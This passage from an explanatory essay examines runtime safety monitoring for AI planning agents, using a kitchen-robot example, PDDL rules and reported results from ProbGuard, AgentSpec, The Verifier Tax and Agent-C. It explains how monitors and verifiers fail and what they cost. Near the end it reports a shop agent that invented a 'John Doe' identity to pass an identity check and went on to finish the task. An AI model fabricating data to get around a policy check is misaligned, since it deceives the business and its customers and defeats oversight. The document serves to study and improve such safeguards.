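Looking again from another viewpoint helps if the towel was hidden and does much less if the model can't make it out. Suppose half of the misses occur because the pan blocks the view, and a second view reveals 80% of those towels. The other half are dark towels on a dark hob, and a second view reveals only 10% of them. The overall miss rate then falls from 10% to 5.5% with one extra look, but only to about 4.3% with two, and nearly all the remaining misses are dark towels. (These rates are invented, and the real ones would be worth measuring.)

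The last reply is to treat unknown facts as unsafe. PDDL does the opposite for the hob, because the safety rule requires an absence and the file's silence counts as one. An engineer can rewrite the rule so that it requires a positive fact:

```
(:action inspect-hob
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (hand-empty)
  :effect (hob-checked))
```

The action "switch on" then gets (hob-checked) as an extra precondition, and any action that puts something on the hob deletes that fact. The planner therefore has to include an inspection, and the monitor records (hob-checked) only if the inspection gives a definite answer that nothing flammable is there. A "skip" counts as a "no", whereas DKPrompt would let the plan continue. A program also has to reject any problem file that lists (hob-checked) at the start, because otherwise the translator could add the fact without an inspection.

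With this change, leaving the towel out of the file is no longer enough to let the robot switch on the hob, because a person or system must first assert that the hob is clear. That should suit current models, which omitted more facts than they invented in the tests by He and colleagues. It doesn't solve the case of the dark towel, because a model that can't see the towel will confidently label the hob clear. The inspection needs the scale to catch that error.

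### Safety rules that people write

A further layer of protection is a short list of rules that people write and a separate program enforces, whatever the translator and the planner produce. In the kitchen, the program could refuse any action that would leave the hob on with something flammable on it. Whether this prevents a fire depends on where the mistake is:

| Mistake | Does the rule prevent the fire? |
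|---|---|
| The translator writes the goal (hob-on) instead of (warm soup) | Yes |
| The generated domain file has no precondition for "switch on" | Yes |
| The plan puts the towel back on the hot hob | Yes |
| The problem file leaves out the towel | No |
| The problem file lists the towel but not as flammable | No |
| The pan boils dry | No, because the rule doesn't mention it |

In the first three rows, the recorded facts are true, and the rule catches a bad goal, a bad domain file or a bad plan. In the next two rows, a recorded fact that the rule relies on is false, so the program evaluates "nothing flammable is on the hob" as true and lets the robot proceed. In the earlier bound on harm, such a rule lowers the risk from wrong goals and wrong planning rules but not the risk from wrong facts.

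Rules of this kind can be very effective when the facts they rely on are correct. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, eliminated all hazardous actions by embodied agents in its tests and prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Checking a rule took milliseconds. However, Dantas and colleagues give a certainty rating of "Very Low" to the broader claim that such enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains.

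It therefore makes sense to prefer rules that depend on easily measured facts. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A program can enforce this rule using only the position of a switch, the robot's location and a clock, so no model has to recognise anything. The rule would not stop the towel from catching fire while the robot is standing next to it, but no mistake in the translator's file can disable the rule.

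### What monitoring costs

A monitor that blocks actions can also prevent the robot from finishing its work. The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes two figures that seem to show how much this matters, though both look different in the original studies. In one household study, monitoring reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. In a study of agents that use software tools, blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

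The 65.37% comes from ProbGuard. It describes each moment by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain of how these situations follow one another from recorded runs, and uses it to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent in the household tests was GPT-4o-mini.

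| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, which is the 65.37% reduction given in the survey. About one run in seven was still unsafe. The survey also gives the completion rate as 80.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59.38% to 47.74%, and 80.4% is the second rate divided by the first.

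Warnings worked much better than stopping. They beat stopping at a threshold of 0.5 on both measures, presumably because an agent that knows about the danger can often find another way to do the task. With the strictest stopping rule, about 87% of runs seem to have ended safely but with the task unfinished, so a household would soon switch that monitor off.

Earlier warnings can also bring more false alarms. In driving tests with a different agent, ProbGuard warned up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms. At a stricter threshold, it warned up to 38.66 seconds in advance but also raised an alarm in every safe drive.

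Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs, although they calculate that a formal guarantee in the household tasks needs at least 530. They ran the household tests in a simulator, where a program turned the environment's observations into the monitor's facts. The results are good evidence that warnings can change what an agent does, but they provide little evidence about how well a monitor would work if it had to identify objects in photographs.

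The other figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents for an airline and an online shop. Simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders, and the agents had to follow a policy, for example by confirming a customer's identity first. In the version with a safety verifier, a second call to the same model checked every proposed action against the policy, and the agent had to revise any action the verifier rejected. In the shop, the verifier caught 94.1% of the forbidden actions proposed by one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

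| Model and setting | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, verifier | Correct but unsafe, no verifier | Correct but unsafe, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even when nothing blocked them, so blocking didn't cause the low rate of safe completion. With blocking, that rate rose a little in three rows and fell in none. The survey's table of ratings nevertheless lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely and correctly. The verifier did clearly add computation, since agents with a verifier and a planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without them.

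Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", which in their system means larger studies would probably produce a substantially different figure. They give the same rating to seven of their nine main claims, including the one about ProbGuard's early warnings. They don't rate the 65.37% figure separately. The models in the shop study are also small by current standards, so stronger agents might recover from a blocked action more often.

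Agent-C, described in the survey, enforces rules without blocking the model's actions. It uses a logic solver while the model is writing, so that the model produces a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The most common violation in the shop study resembles the missing towel. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs, the agent used made-up data, typically an invented customer or order number. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give any details, so the agent carried out the identity check with a false identity, looking up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

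The verifier seems to have missed many such cases. It lets an action through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded. Nearly all the unsafe successes therefore probably involved violations that the verifier had approved. That is hard to reconcile with its 94.1% catch rate unless it was checking for different violations. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from. They propose a program that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool result contains it, but they have not tested this. In the kitchen example, a similar program would accept "nothing is on the hob" only if a reading from the scale supported it.
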